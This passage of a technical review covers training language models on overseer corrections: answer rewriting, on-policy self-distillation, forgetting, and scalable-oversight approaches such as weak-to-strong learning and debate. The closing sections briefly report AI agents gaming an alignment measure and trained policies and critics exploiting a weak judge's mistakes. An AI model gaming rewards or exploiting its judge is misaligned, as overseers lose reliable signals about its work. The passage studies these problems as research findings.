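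On a dataset about calling software tools, training raised accuracy from 19.6% to 36.6% with rewritten answers and to 34.8% with the originals. Training on the originals also cut the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 29.4% to 21.5%, while training on the rewritten answers left it at 29.1%. Rewriting protected safety less reliably. The share of safe replies to attempts to bypass the model's safeguards fell from 88.9% to 54.8% after training on GSM8K's original solutions, and to 65.6% after training on rewritten ones.

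Yang and colleagues also mixed rewritten and original answers in different proportions. The higher the rewritten share, the less the model forgot.

*Mind the Gap* (Zhao, Zhao et al., 2025) adds a step before the rewriting. The model first tries each problem ten times without help. If any attempt is right, one of the correct solutions becomes the training target. Otherwise the model reads the reference solution and tries ten more times "in your own way", and if those attempts also fail, the reference itself becomes the target. The figures below are average accuracy on five mathematics tests. DFT, described earlier, gives unlikely tokens less weight.

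| Training | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama 3.1 8B Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.7 | 15.4 |
| SFT on reference solutions | 23.2 | 11.4 |
| SFT after rewriting | 30.3 | 19.1 |
| DFT on reference solutions | 36.6 | 22.5 |
| DFT after rewriting | 42.0 | 24.1 |

Much of this improvement comes from solutions the model found unaided, which contain no correction. With DFT on the Qwen model, replacing only the references for problems it had solved unaided raised the average from 36.6 to 38.8. Adding the restatements raised it about 3 more points, to 42.0.

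### How close restatements come to the model's own text

Zhao and colleagues also measured the average log-probability of each kind of solution.

| Problems | Reference, Qwen | Model's version, Qwen | Reference, Llama | Model's version, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved unaided | −184 | −83 | −193 | −128 |
| Solved after reading the reference | −281 | −259 | −342 | −303 |
| Not solved either way | −296 | – | −388 | – |

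Restating removed only 21 nats of surprise in one model and 38 in the other, about a tenth of the total, compared with about half in the migraine example. These problems are harder, and the totals depend on length, so a long restatement could still be closer to the model's own text per token. But the figures are also consistent with the model assigning low probability to the reasoning itself, more than to its wording. The model had failed ten times on these problems, whereas in the migraine case it could already have reported the finding in its own words.

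Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Patch the Distribution Mismatch*, point to another reason. A model writes its restatement with the reference in the prompt, so the text may be natural there and still be unlikely when the model sees only the question. They therefore train a copy of the model to rewrite solutions, using RL with the reward

$$r = g\,\big(1+\lambda_1\,r_{\text{likelihood}}+\lambda_2\,r_{\text{diversity}}\big)$$

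The gate $g$ is 1 if the final answer is right and an AI judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, accepts the reasoning, and 0 otherwise. The second term rewards text to which the original model assigns high probability given the question alone, and the third rewards variety among accepted rewrites. The coefficients $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ set their weights. As before, the reference becomes the target when a rewrite fails the check.

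| Training | Maths, Llama 3.2 3B | General skills, Llama 3.2 3B | Maths, Mistral 7B | General skills, Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9 | 45.2 | 10.6 | 40.5 |
| SFT on references | 21.8 | 37.3 | 15.4 | 32.8 |
| SFT, Yang and colleagues' rewriting | 19.8 | 40.3 | 13.8 | 35.4 |
| SFT, Zhao and colleagues' rewriting | 20.3 | 40.4 | 14.6 | 34.4 |
| SFT, trained rewriter | 21.1 | 43.2 | 16.5 | 37.6 |
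| RL | 19.8 | 43.2 | 13.6 | 36.3 |

In this comparison, simply asking the model to rewrite the solutions protected some general skills but lost more than half of the Llama model's gain in mathematics. Both earlier groups reported more favourable results for rewriting. In Zhao and colleagues' experiment, SFT on the references had made the Llama model worse than no training, so rewriting had a weak baseline to beat.

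The trained rewriter kept most of the gain and more of the general skills, and the likelihood reward accounts for much of the difference. Without that reward, the Llama model's general score fell from 43.2 to 39.4, slightly below its score with Yang and colleagues' untrained rewriting. Putting a solution in the model's own words is therefore not enough to prevent forgetting if the model would still be unlikely to produce those words without the reference.

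Results were similar on medical exam questions. SFT on the original answers raised accuracy from 50.2% to 64.8% but lowered general skills by 9.6 points. With a rewriter trained on medical data, accuracy reached 64.0% and general skills fell by only 0.5 points. A rewriter trained only on mathematics did nearly as well, with 63.9% accuracy and a 2.0-point drop. Reusing a rewriter across domains saves compute, since training the rewriter took 38 GPU-hours, compared with under 6 for the fine-tuning itself.

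Average surprise per token can make a rewrite look more natural than it is. Wang and colleagues show three solutions to a problem that asks for the largest three-digit base-8 number divisible by 7. The original averages 0.74 nats per token, a plain rewrite 0.63, and the trained rewriter's version 0.44. That version opens with a step called "Understand the problem" that repeats the question. Predictable filler lowers the average without making any step of the argument more familiar.

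### Dropped qualifications

Most of these filters check final answers. That works reasonably well in mathematics, but a summary has no single answer to compare, and "the drug is an effective treatment" does not contradict "the drug reduced migraine days". A likelihood reward makes the problem worse because it scores the vague sentence higher whenever both pass the filter.

Li and colleagues recognise that rewrites can drift from the original meaning. They compare each rewrite with the overseer's answer using a sentence encoder, a network that turns each text into a vector, and keep the overseer's answer if the two vectors are not similar enough. Another model then merges each accepted rewrite with the original answer, which might restore lost details, and several judge models check the result. Similarity scores may still miss a dropped qualification, since the vague migraine sentence shares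 its topic and many words with the accurate one.

An AI judge is not a safe substitute, because every restatement is a broad rewrite, and the judges in *Same Change, Different Meaning* often missed altered claims in broad rewrites. A checklist helped most of those judges, so an overseer could supply a list of points the restatement must keep, such as "reduced, not cured", along with the correction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not compared their judge's decisions with human annotations, so any errors the judge makes could affect both the rewriter and the data the rewriter produces.

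### Copied text and copied answers

A model can also pass the filter by repeating the overseer. The prompts include instructions against this (Wang and colleagues tell the model not to copy the solution verbatim), but checking the final answer doesn't catch it. Copying is fairly easy to detect, because a copied sentence shares long runs of words with the correction and the model gives it low probability when the correction is removed from the prompt. Training on copied text that passes the filter is close to direct SFT on the overseer's wording.

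Copied conclusions are harder to catch. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, the model has to add 54,872 and 1,969, and the critique of its first attempt gives the correct sum, 56,841. In its second attempt, the model works out 56,861, writes that it must be precise, and then gives 56,841. The answer is right, but training on this text would teach a model that can't see the critique to replace its own result with a number it has no way of knowing.

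A Knights and Knaves example has the same fault. The critique calls the first attempt circular and suggests testing assumptions for contradictions. The second attempt mentions truth tables and contradiction tests, carries out neither, and then states who is lying. Its answer is consistent with every statement in the puzzle, but the text never derives it. Rewarding the final answer reinforces all of that text. Wang and colleagues' judge of reasoning is meant to reject such cases.

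### Corrections the filter rejects

Models tend to fail to restate the corrections that are furthest from what they could already do. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the reference solution ended up as the target for 16% of problems for Qwen and 10% for Llama. Those references were also the least likely texts in the dataset. Falling back on the reference therefore means using direct SFT where its risks are greatest.

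The alternative is to discard the failures. Wang and colleagues tried this with Llama 3.2 3B, whose rewriter had passed the check on 37,483 of 50,000 solutions (75%). Training on only those successes lowered the mathematics score from 21.1 to 20.3 and raised the general score from 43.2 to 43.7. An average score does not show which problems the model stopped learning from. An overseer who discards failures should at least record them, since they show where the model could not use the correction.

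Smaller models fail more often. The trained rewriter's pass rate was 60% for a 1-billion-parameter model and 77% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

### Corrections the model does not understand

Restating depends on the model being able to use the feedback, and Song and colleagues' results, like Scheurer and colleagues' early test, suggest that it sometimes can't. Before training, a critique raised the success rate of Song and colleagues' model from 37.6% to 58.3% on MATH500, but only from 5.8% to 11.9% on Knights and Knaves. It made no difference on Shortest Path, even though some critiques spelled out the route. Training on second attempts later raised the scores on the last two tasks above 80%, so a model can learn to use feedback, but it needs some successful revisions to learn from.

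A correction can also contain a fact that the model has never encountered. If the overseer mentions a later trial that found no benefit, the model can report it in its own words and pass any check that the meaning is preserved. The restated sentence may then be only moderately unlikely overall, with most of the surprise in the trial's name and result. The fact is still new to the model, so fine-tuning on the restatement can still encourage the model to invent facts.

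## Self-distillation with the correction in view

A model that restates a correction writes its new answer with the correction in its prompt, so the text can still be unlikely once the correction is gone. On-policy self-distillation avoids this by training on an answer the model wrote before it saw any correction. A copy of the model that can see the correction then scores that answer token by token:

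1. The model answers the prompt $x$ by itself, producing $y$.
2. The overseer responds with $c$, which can be a full rewrite, a minimal edit or a comment.
3. The copy receives $x$ and $c$, then reads $y$ one token at a time. At each position it gives every possible next token a probability, but it writes nothing.
4. Training moves the model's own next-token probabilities, computed from $x$ alone, towards the copy's.

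Researchers call the model the student and its copy, which also sees the correction, the self-teacher. The two start with the same parameters, so any initial difference between their probabilities comes from the correction.

### The advantage of each token

Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, show that this is a form of RL in which every possible next token $v$ at position $t$ has its own advantage:

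$$A_t(v) = \log\pi(v\mid x, c, y_{<t}) - \log\pi(v\mid x, y_{<t})$$

An advantage in RL measures how much better a choice is than what the policy usually does. Here a token's advantage is positive if the correction makes the token more likely and negative if it makes it less likely. Suppose the overseer's comment on the migraine draft is "overstated: reduced, not cured". For three of the draft's tokens, with illustrative probabilities:

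| Token in the draft | Probability without the comment | Probability with it | Advantage, nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "drug" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "cures" | 0.40 | 0.004 | −4.6 |
| "migraine" | 0.80 | 0.76 | −0.05 |

Training makes "cures" less likely and leaves the probability of "drug" unchanged. The word "migraine" completes a false claim but gets almost no penalty, because the copy evaluates it after "The drug cures", where it is the natural next word. GRPO, a common RL method that compares each answer's reward with its group's average, would give all three tokens the same advantage.

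Over a whole answer, the advantages add up to the answer's log-probability with the correction in the prompt minus its log-probability without it. The accurate restatement in the migraine example had log-probabilities of −20 and −37, so its total is 17. Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, interpret this total as a reward. Anyone who knew $\pi^*$, the best policy under a KL penalty, could rearrange its formula to recover the reward:

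$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log\pi^*(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big] + \text{constant}$$

They use the current policy as the reference and assume that the informed copy approximates $\pi^*$. The reward is then proportional to the sum of the advantages. If the assumption holds, the copy is already the best compromise between following the correction and staying close to the current policy.

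### What happens to the overseer's wording

SFT and DPO both compute the log-probability of the overseer's full rewrite, −75 in the migraine example, and try to raise it. Self-distillation doesn't compute it, because the rewrite stays in the copy's prompt and training scores only the tokens in the model's own answer. The overseer's "Sufferers lost fewer days to their headaches" doesn't provide a next word after the model's "The drug", so the copy has to continue the model's sentence in a way that fits.

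The model can still learn the overseer's phrasing if the copy tends to quote the correction. At the first position, such a copy would give "Sufferers" a high probability, and training would push the model towards it. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore show the copy an example answer and ask for "a response of your own". On a test of calling software tools, the copy was right every time, compared with 42% of the time for the model without the example. The copy's distribution was 0.68 nats from the original model's, compared with 1.26 nats for a model after SFT on the same examples.

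How far training can raise a word the model rarely uses depends on the loss. The loss that takes the least compute scores only the token the model wrote. Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, explain that when such an update lowers one token's score, it raises all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, whether or not the copy favours them. A fuller loss compares the model's and the copy's distributions over the whole vocabulary. If the copy's distribution comes first in the KL divergence, the gradient pushes each token's score by the copy's probability minus the model's. This is the SFT gradient with the copy's probabilities in place of a single target word.

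| Next word after "The drug" | Probability without the comment | Probability with it | Push when only "cures" is scored | Push over the whole vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "cures" | 0.40 | 0.004 | −2.8 | −0.40 |
| "prevents" | 0.10 | 0.01 | +0.46 | −0.09 |
| "reduced" | 0.05 | 0.60 | +0.23 | +0.55 |

The last two columns are on different scales, but their signs can be compared. The sampled-token version raises "prevents", which is also false, twice as much as it raises "reduced". Over many samples this would partly correct itself, since the model would sometimes write "reduced" and get a positive advantage for it. If "reduced" had started with a probability of one in a million, the model would almost never write it, and the sampled-token version would give it almost no push, while the full version would still push it by about 0.60.

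Shenfeld and colleagues found that the full comparison with the copy first worked best, although their theory puts the model first. To save memory, Hübotter and colleagues compare only the model's 100 or so most likely tokens individually and group the rest together. Tokens outside that list get no training signal of their own, so this version is less suited to teaching vocabulary the model almost never uses.

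### Learning from complete answers

Shenfeld and colleagues call their method self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT). Yang, Pang and colleagues had used the same name in 2024 for ordinary SFT on answers that the model had restated. In the newer method, the copy sees a complete example answer to each question, which resembles a full rewrite except that there is no draft. Shenfeld and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on three tasks and measured its old skills on six general tests, where it had averaged 65.5 before training.

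| New task | Before training | SFT | SDFT | Old skills after SFT | Old skills after SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SDFT learned more than SFT and forgot far less. But Shenfeld and colleagues chose each method's settings only by its score on the new task. When Joshi and colleagues chose settings with forgetting in mind as well, the gap largely closed on science and tool use, so a careful developer would lose less by using SFT than the table shows.

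The method also taught facts the model could not have known. The researchers generated questions from Wikipedia articles on natural disasters from 2025, after the model's training data ended. The model trained with SDFT answered 89% with every detail right, compared with 80% for SFT. On indirect questions, such as which countries needed humanitarian aid that year, the scores were 98% and 80%. A model can't sample the name of an earthquake missing from its training data, so the result shows the value of comparing whole distributions. These scores cover only the new facts, so they don't show whether learning them made the model invent others.

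When the copy taught facts after seeing only the article, the strict score was 75%. The score reached 89% when the copy also saw the answer to the question. An overseer who provides a source document without saying which part matters may therefore get a weaker result.

Scoring the model's own answers also did better than having the informed copy write answers for the model to imitate. On tool use, both ways of training on the copy's answers beat SFT on the examples but did worse than SDFT. However, SDFT takes about four times as long as SFT because the model has to generate an answer at every step.

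Other limits come from the copy itself. Small models make poor use of an example in the prompt. On the chemistry questions, SDFT did worse than SFT with a 3-billion-parameter model, but 4 points better at 7 billion and 7 points better at 14 billion. The trained model also sometimes began answers with phrases such as "Based on the text" when it had been given no text. Ignoring the first few tokens in the loss removed most of these openings, though Shenfeld and colleagues admit that this is a stopgap. They also had difficulty turning a model that answers directly into one that reasons step by step. If an overseer rewrites a full response mainly to change its structure, a method that keeps the model's own way of writing may not transfer that change.

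### Learning from comments and error messages

Hübotter and colleagues' version, self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), can turn feedback into a token-level signal even when the feedback contains no replacement text. In their simplest example, a user asks for a function that returns all numbers from 1 to $n$, and the model writes one that includes $n$. The feedback is "Don't include n." When the copy rereads the code with this feedback in view, its probabilities drop at the few tokens that make the range include $n$ and hardly change elsewhere.

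In the main experiment, Qwen3-8B solved 131 competitive programming problems from LiveCodeBench. The copy saw error messages and failed tests, or another of the model's attempts if one had succeeded.

| Training | Programming problems | Average of held-out tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.9 | 43.5 |
| RL with GRPO | 41.2 | 41.8 |
| SFT on the informed copy's answers | 42.7 | 41.4 |
| SDPO | 48.8 | 42.4 |

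SDPO reached GRPO's final score with a quarter as many generated answers. Training used half the tests for each problem and the evaluation used all of them, so the scores measure how well the model learned these problems more than how well it programs in general. The differences in retained skills are small.

The method also made progress on problems that the model almost never solved. The researchers took nine problems that the model had less than a 3% chance of solving in 64 attempts, and trained it on one problem at a time. Within 2,750 attempts, SDPO found a solution in 53.2% of runs, compared with 41.5% for repeated sampling and 35.6% for a long conversation that kept the feedback in the prompt. SDPO alone solved one of the problems, after 321 attempts. On most of the nine problems, even the informed copy failed every attempt at the start of training. Unlike a right-or-wrong reward,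 an error message can guide training before the model has produced a correct answer.

Adding the model's own draft to the feedback the copy sees lowered the trained model's accuracy from 48.3% to 44.5%. When the copy wrote answers with the draft in view, its code produced the same output as the draft 30.0% of the time, compared with 10.1% without it. This is a concern for minimal edits because they consist mostly of the draft.

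### Critiques that keep the correct steps

Kara and Ersoy (2026), in *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, describe a way to avoid this problem. They trained the small model Qwen3-1.7B on mathematics problems and varied only what the copy saw. In one condition, the copy saw a reference solution. In the other, it saw a critique from a larger model, QwQ-32B, which compared the attempt with the reference, copied the correct steps, replaced the first wrong one and continued from there. A third run used GRPO, where the only feedback was whether the final answer was right.

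Average accuracy was 35.83% with the critique, 30.56% with the reference solution and 19.72% with reward alone. The critic had also read the reference, so the critique contained much the same mathematics, in a form closer to the model's attempt.

The token advantages suggest why the form mattered. The reference solution used different notation and took a different route, so the copy lowered the probability of almost every token in the attempt, even when the attempt was entirely correct. The migraine rewrite could likewise lead the copy to penalise "The drug reduced" in an accurate draft because the overseer had begun with "Sufferers", even though the overseer's wording is never a target here.

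Kara and Ersoy also tried other kinds of critique:

| What the copy sees | Advantages on correct steps | Advantages on the wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | Mostly negative | Negative |
| "This step is correct", without the step's text | Mostly negative | – |
| The whole attempt, followed by a correction | Positive | Mostly positive |
| Correct steps copied, wrong step replaced | Positive | Strongly negative |

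They attribute the pattern to induction heads, parts of the network that continue a sequence the way it continued earlier in the prompt. If the prompt repeats the mistake, the copy predicts it again, even when a correction appears later in the prompt. This would explain Hübotter and colleagues' trouble with drafts. It also suggests giving the copy the edited text without the original. The corrected steps have the same form as those in InT, but here they serve only as context for scoring.

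The evidence is thin. The test set had 30 problems with 12 attempts each, so the three scores correspond to 129, 110 and 71 correct attempts out of 360. Kara and Ersoy picked the best checkpoint separately for each measure, using the same 30 problems, which inflates all the scores. They also kept only problems that the critic could solve and the small model could sometimes solve. When an attempt was hopeless from the start, the critic wrote its own complete solution, and the advantages looked like those from the reference.

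### A signal that fades along the answer

The word "migraine" received no penalty because the copy read it after "cures". The same thing happens on a larger scale in long answers. *Speculative Self-Distillation enables Efficient Knowledge Internalization* (Talaei, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the informed copy's next-token distribution diverged from the model's at each position. On questions about a recent cyclone, the divergence fell from 1.5 to 2 nats per token at the start of the model's answers to about 0.5 by the 75th token. On chemistry questions, it was 3.3 times as large in the first quarter of an answer as in the last, and beyond token 512 it was a seventeenth of its value near the beginning.

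Once the model has written a few sentences without the correction, the copy can do little except continue them plausibly. Much of the later text will also never recur, because if training teaches the model not to write "cures", there is little benefit in also teaching it how to finish a sentence that contains "cures". When the copy writes the whole answer, its divergence from the model stays high throughout, but the model then trains on text it would not have produced.

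In speculative self-distillation, the model writes by default, but the system compares the model's and the copy's distributions before each token. If they differ by more than a threshold, the copy generates the next token and the model continues from there. In the migraine draft, the copy might supply "reduced" after "The drug", and the model would then learn how to continue from the right word. The loss still applies to every token, whichever of the two generated it. A threshold near zero lets the copy write wherever the distributions differ, while a high enough one gives ordinary on-policy training.

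On three tasks, this method came within 1.4 points of on-policy accuracy or slightly exceeded it, with 38% to 69% fewer training tokens. On the chemistry questions, it reached the on-policy level in about 130 minutes instead of 414, though it needed a second processor for the copy. In one set of runs, the copy generated up to 43% of the tokens early in training and 1% to 5% by the end, although no schedule reduced its share.

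The forgetting results look even better for the speculative method. After chemistry training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's average on six general tests fell by 1.4 points with the speculative method, 4.5 with on-policy self-distillation and 6.6 with SFT on the copy's answers. Its chemistry scores were 73.5%, 71.0% and 65.0%, respectively.

Letting the copy write may not have caused the improvement in retention. The speculative run used a lower learning rate than the others, 3 × 10⁻⁵ against 5 × 10⁻⁵, and a lower rate by itself reduces forgetting. Nearly all of its advantage over on-policy training came from one test of following precise instructions, on which it scored 66.8 against 49.5. Shenfeld and colleagues had already trained the same model on the same chemistry data with on-policy self-distillation, and their model lost only 1.0 point on average and scored 66.8 on that test. With the newer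 Qwen3-4B, Talaei and colleagues saw little difference between any of the methods. The saving in training tokens is better established than the reduction in forgetting.

### Reasoning models that stop doubting

An informed copy has little reason to hesitate because it has seen the answer, but a model without the answer may need to. In *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models*, Kaur, Ri and colleagues (2026) trained five models that reason at length before answering, using a copy of each that saw full solutions to mathematics problems. All five scored lower on competition tests afterwards, by 0.8 to 6.4 points.

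For the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, they also tried a larger model as the teacher:

| Teacher | Sees the solution | Average accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 39.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 35.0% |
| Copy of the model | Yes | 30.8% |

The larger model helped as a teacher only when it hadn't seen the solution, so scoring the student's own text wasn't the problem. The token scores suggest that the informed teacher may have failed because it discouraged phrases like "But wait", giving both words a lower probability than the student had. In an attempt that went on to reach the right answer, it gave one "but" a probability about 330,000 times lower than the student's. After training with the informed teacher, Qwen3-1.7B wrote "wait" 2.5 times per thousand tokens, down from 3.9. Training with the uninformed teacher left the rate almost unchanged.

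Kaur and colleagues do not claim to have shown that losing these words caused the loss of accuracy. *Understanding Reasoning in LLMs through Strategic Information Allocation under Uncertainty* (2026) tested this more directly by fine-tuning models on 800 of their own solutions, generated without expressions of uncertainty. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, one reasoning model's score fell from 50% to 30%, and three other models also got worse. Because the models wrote the solutions themselves, training on another author's writing can't explain the decline. *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (2026) also reports that self-distillation can suppress expressions of uncertainty, and warns that models may then give wrong answers with unwarranted confidence.

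In other experiments, the same change accompanied higher accuracy. Hübotter and colleagues' trained models gave much shorter answers than GRPO's, up to 11 times shorter on chemistry questions, where they were also more accurate. One of GRPO's answers contained "Wait" 25 times and kept returning to the same points. Shenfeld and colleagues raised a reasoning model's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2% to 43.7%, while SFT on the same short answers lowered it to 23.5%.

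Reasoning length may explain part of the disagreement. Kaur and colleagues found that self-distillation improved results when they capped answers at 4,000 to 8,000 tokens, but worsened them at caps of 32,000 and above, where the original models benefited from longer reasoning. The medical answers averaged about 4,200 tokens.

When the copy saw only the final answer instead of the full solution, the models stayed closer to their original performance on long problems but improved less on short ones. Kaur and colleagues point to the coding model Composer 2.5, whose developer, Cursor, inserts a short hint into the copy's prompt. For a reasoning model, then, a comment or a minimal edit may be safer than a full solution. Turning off the model's long reasoning during training also avoided the loss. Qwen3-4B kept its average score of 59% when it trained without long reasoning and used it only in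 the test.

### Collapse late in training

The copy usually changes along with the model, which lets the copy improve but can destabilise training. In Hübotter and colleagues' programming experiment, a copy that always had the model's latest parameters reached 36.1% before training diverged. A frozen copy reached 48.8%, and one that followed the model slowly reached 49.3%.

The early lead may not last, even with a slowly changing copy. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Group-Relative and Self-Distillation Policy Optimization via Sample Routing*, trained Qwen3-8B for longer on four science tasks and tool use. The table gives the best average accuracy each method had reached by each time.

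| Training time | GRPO | SDPO | SRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 61.8% | 64.8% | 66.9% |
| 5 hours | 72.5% | 71.1% | 75.5% |
| 10 hours | 74.0% | 71.1% | 77.4% |

SDPO's best score didn't improve after five hours, and its accuracy on chemistry later collapsed. But in Hübotter and colleagues' results for the same model and tasks, SDPO is still ahead of GRPO at five hours, by 72.0% to 70.4%. Most of the discrepancy comes from biology, where GRPO did much better in Li and colleagues' runs, so it is uncertain when GRPO overtakes SDPO.

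Li and colleagues identify two causes. The first is that SDPO also trains on attempts that are already right, using another right attempt as the correction. The copy then penalises one good solution for differing from another, much as Kara and Ersoy's reference solution did. Performance got worse when Li and colleagues applied self-distillation only to correct attempts, while applying it only to failed ones kept most of the benefit. The second cause is that the copy's predictions become less certain during training, so the signal it provides gets noisier.

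Their remedy, sample-routed policy optimisation (SRPO), uses self-distillation for failed attempts and GRPO for the rest. It also weights each token in a failed attempt in proportion to $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the copy's next-token distribution. This suits corrections better than the entropy weighting that Diao and colleagues used with SFT, which gave almost no weight to any word that contradicted a confident prediction. If the model confidently predicts "cures" and the copy confidently predicts "reduced", SRPO gives that position a high weight.

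## What this means for overseeing models that are hard to supervise

When the informed copy gives high probability to "reduced" where the model wrote "cures", self-distillation teaches the model that change even if the overseer was wrong. Every other training method also uses the correction without checking whether it is right. This becomes riskier as models take on work that an overseer cannot fully check alone, such as a long program or a research report. Supervising such work is the problem of scalable oversight, and most proposed solutions give the overseer help from AI.

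*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) traces two versions of the idea. Amodei and colleagues asked in 2016 how to make good use of limited human oversight, and Bowman and colleagues focused in 2022 on systems that might outperform their supervisors at most of the relevant skills. The paper found no documented case of a leading laboratory using such a protocol in production.

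### What each kind of feedback asks for

People can usually judge an answer faster and more easily than write a good one, as McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) note in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. The forms of feedback differ in how much writing and skill they require.

| Feedback | What the overseer has to do | What training receives | What a less capable overseer may do |
|---|---|---|---|
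| Comparison | Recognise the better answer | Which answer won | Prefer the one that only looks better |
| Comment | Find a fault and describe it | The fault, but no replacement | Object to something correct |
| Minimal edit | Find a fault and know what should replace it | The fault and its replacement | Insert an error, or leave other faults in place |
| Full rewrite | Do the whole task | A complete answer in the overseer's phrasing | Lower the quality of the whole answer |

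A mistaken rewrite can do more damage than a mistaken comparison, because a comparison carries at most one bit of information, while a rewrite supplies a whole answer's worth of wrong targets. Asking for more detailed feedback therefore makes sense only where the overseer is likely to be right. The extra time is less of a concern, since marking faults took annotators little longer than ranking answers.

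### When the overseer knows more

A neurologist who corrects the migraine summary knows what the trial found, but it is hard to teach that content to a model that would never use the neurologist's words. *Against mimicry*, a post by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on the website Arbital, considers a general form of this problem, using the example of an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. Such a system seems safe because it would never do anything the user wouldn't. But people and machines have different abilities, so the system often can't imitate its user exactly, and the closest it can get may be useless.

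In Christiano's example, a person stacks some blocks in three seconds 95% of the time and knocks them over the other 5%. A robot can stack them only slowly, in ten seconds, but it can knock them over just as the person does. If the robot always fails, its KL divergence from the person, with the robot's distribution first, is

$$1\times\log\frac{1}{0.05}\approx 3.0 \text{ nats}$$

If the robot ever stacks the blocks slowly, the divergence is infinite, because the person never does that. The best imitation by this measure is to fail every time. Putting the person's distribution first, as SFT does, doesn't help. The robot can never stack the blocks in three seconds, so the divergence is infinite whatever the robot does.

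Language models give every text some probability, so the infinities become large finite numbers, but a model may still copy only the part of a demonstration that it finds easy, such as the neurologist's cautious tone. The overseer wants an accurate summary in the model's own words, which corresponds to stacking the blocks slowly, but never demonstrates one. Christiano's fallback is to have a rater score how well each action reproduces the intended behaviour, though he acknowledges that maximising a score has its own problems.

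*Mimicry and meeting halfway*, also by Christiano, proposes that the expert adapt instead. Hugh, a human, and Arthur, an AI system, both attempt a task, and a second AI system, Eva, guesses which of them produced each result. Arthur tries to pass for Hugh. Hugh must always complete the task but otherwise tries to pass for Arthur, so he looks for a way of doing it that Arthur could match. If Eva can't tell them apart, Arthur has learned the task, since she could otherwise recognise his failures. Nobody in the game maximises a real-world outcome, which Christiano sees as its main safety advantage.

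Similarly, an overseer can draft several versions of a correction and submit the one to which the model assigns the highest probability, provided it still makes the point. In the migraine example, the overseer would submit "The drug reduced the number of migraine days" (−37) instead of the full rewrite (−75).

Christiano raises several difficulties. Arthur can learn only what he and Hugh can both do in a way that Eva can't distinguish, which may be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, they have no shared way of moving. Similarly, if the model has never heard of a trial, no wording will make a mention of it likely under the model. Hugh also has to understand how Eva tells him apart from Arthur. A companion post, *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, suggests that Eva could settle on her model first, so that Hugh can inspect it before acting.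 The game also takes a lot of human work, so Christiano would eventually run it on only a few decisions.

The most serious limitation for scalable oversight is that Eva has to recognise success. She can't use log-probability to do this, because the vague "effective treatment", at −31, has a higher log-probability than every accurate version.

### When the model is more capable

If the model already writes better summaries than its overseer, training on the overseer's rewrites may make it worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' results with preferred answers from weaker models suggest this. The overseer may still be able to tell which of two summaries is better, or notice that one contradicts the trial's figures.

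Research on weak-to-strong generalisation asks how much a strong model can learn from a weaker one's labels. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) describes the founding result, from 2023, in which a model at the level of GPT-4 learned from one at the level of GPT-2 and outperformed it. Researchers usually report the share of the performance gap that the student recovers:

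$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{trained student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student's full ability} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60% and the student could score 80% when trained on perfect labels, a student that scores 65% when trained on the teacher's labels has recovered a quarter of the 20-point gap.

A student can outperform its teacher if it learns what the labels have in common before it learns the teacher's individual mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analysed this in small image networks. With plenty of data, the student corrected the teacher's labels early in training, but further training could make the student worse. An overseer who can't tell good answers from bad won't know when to stop training. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the strong model often did worse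 than its weak teachers when the data changed between training and testing.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) shows how much results depend on the method. Two researchers spent a week tuning four existing methods and recovered 23% of the performance gap between a 0.5-billion-parameter teacher and a 4-billion-parameter student. A team of Claude agents then recovered 97%. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reports that the improvement did not carry over to a production model, and Anthropic describes agents gaming the measure in unexpected ways.

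The teachers in these experiments gave labels and did not rewrite the student's answers. The results therefore show that weak judgements can be useful, but they don't compare judging with writing.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used RL to train a Gemini model on mathematics problems with a weak judge. The judge, a smaller, frozen Gemini model, decided whether each answer was right. In the baseline, it saw only the solution. In the debate version, the trained model also played a critic, which argued against the solution and earned more reward the less the judge accepted that solution.

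| Reward from | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge who also reads a critique | 74.7% |
| Known correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate's gain at the peak was small, but its advantage afterwards matters more. The baseline went on to exploit the judge's mistakes and lost accuracy, while debate largely maintained its accuracy. However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge when it could write at length, so the researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words or fewer. Debate is attractive for corrections because no one has to write a replacement answer. The policy trains on its own text, and the overseer only has to judge that text, with help.

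### Help from AI critics

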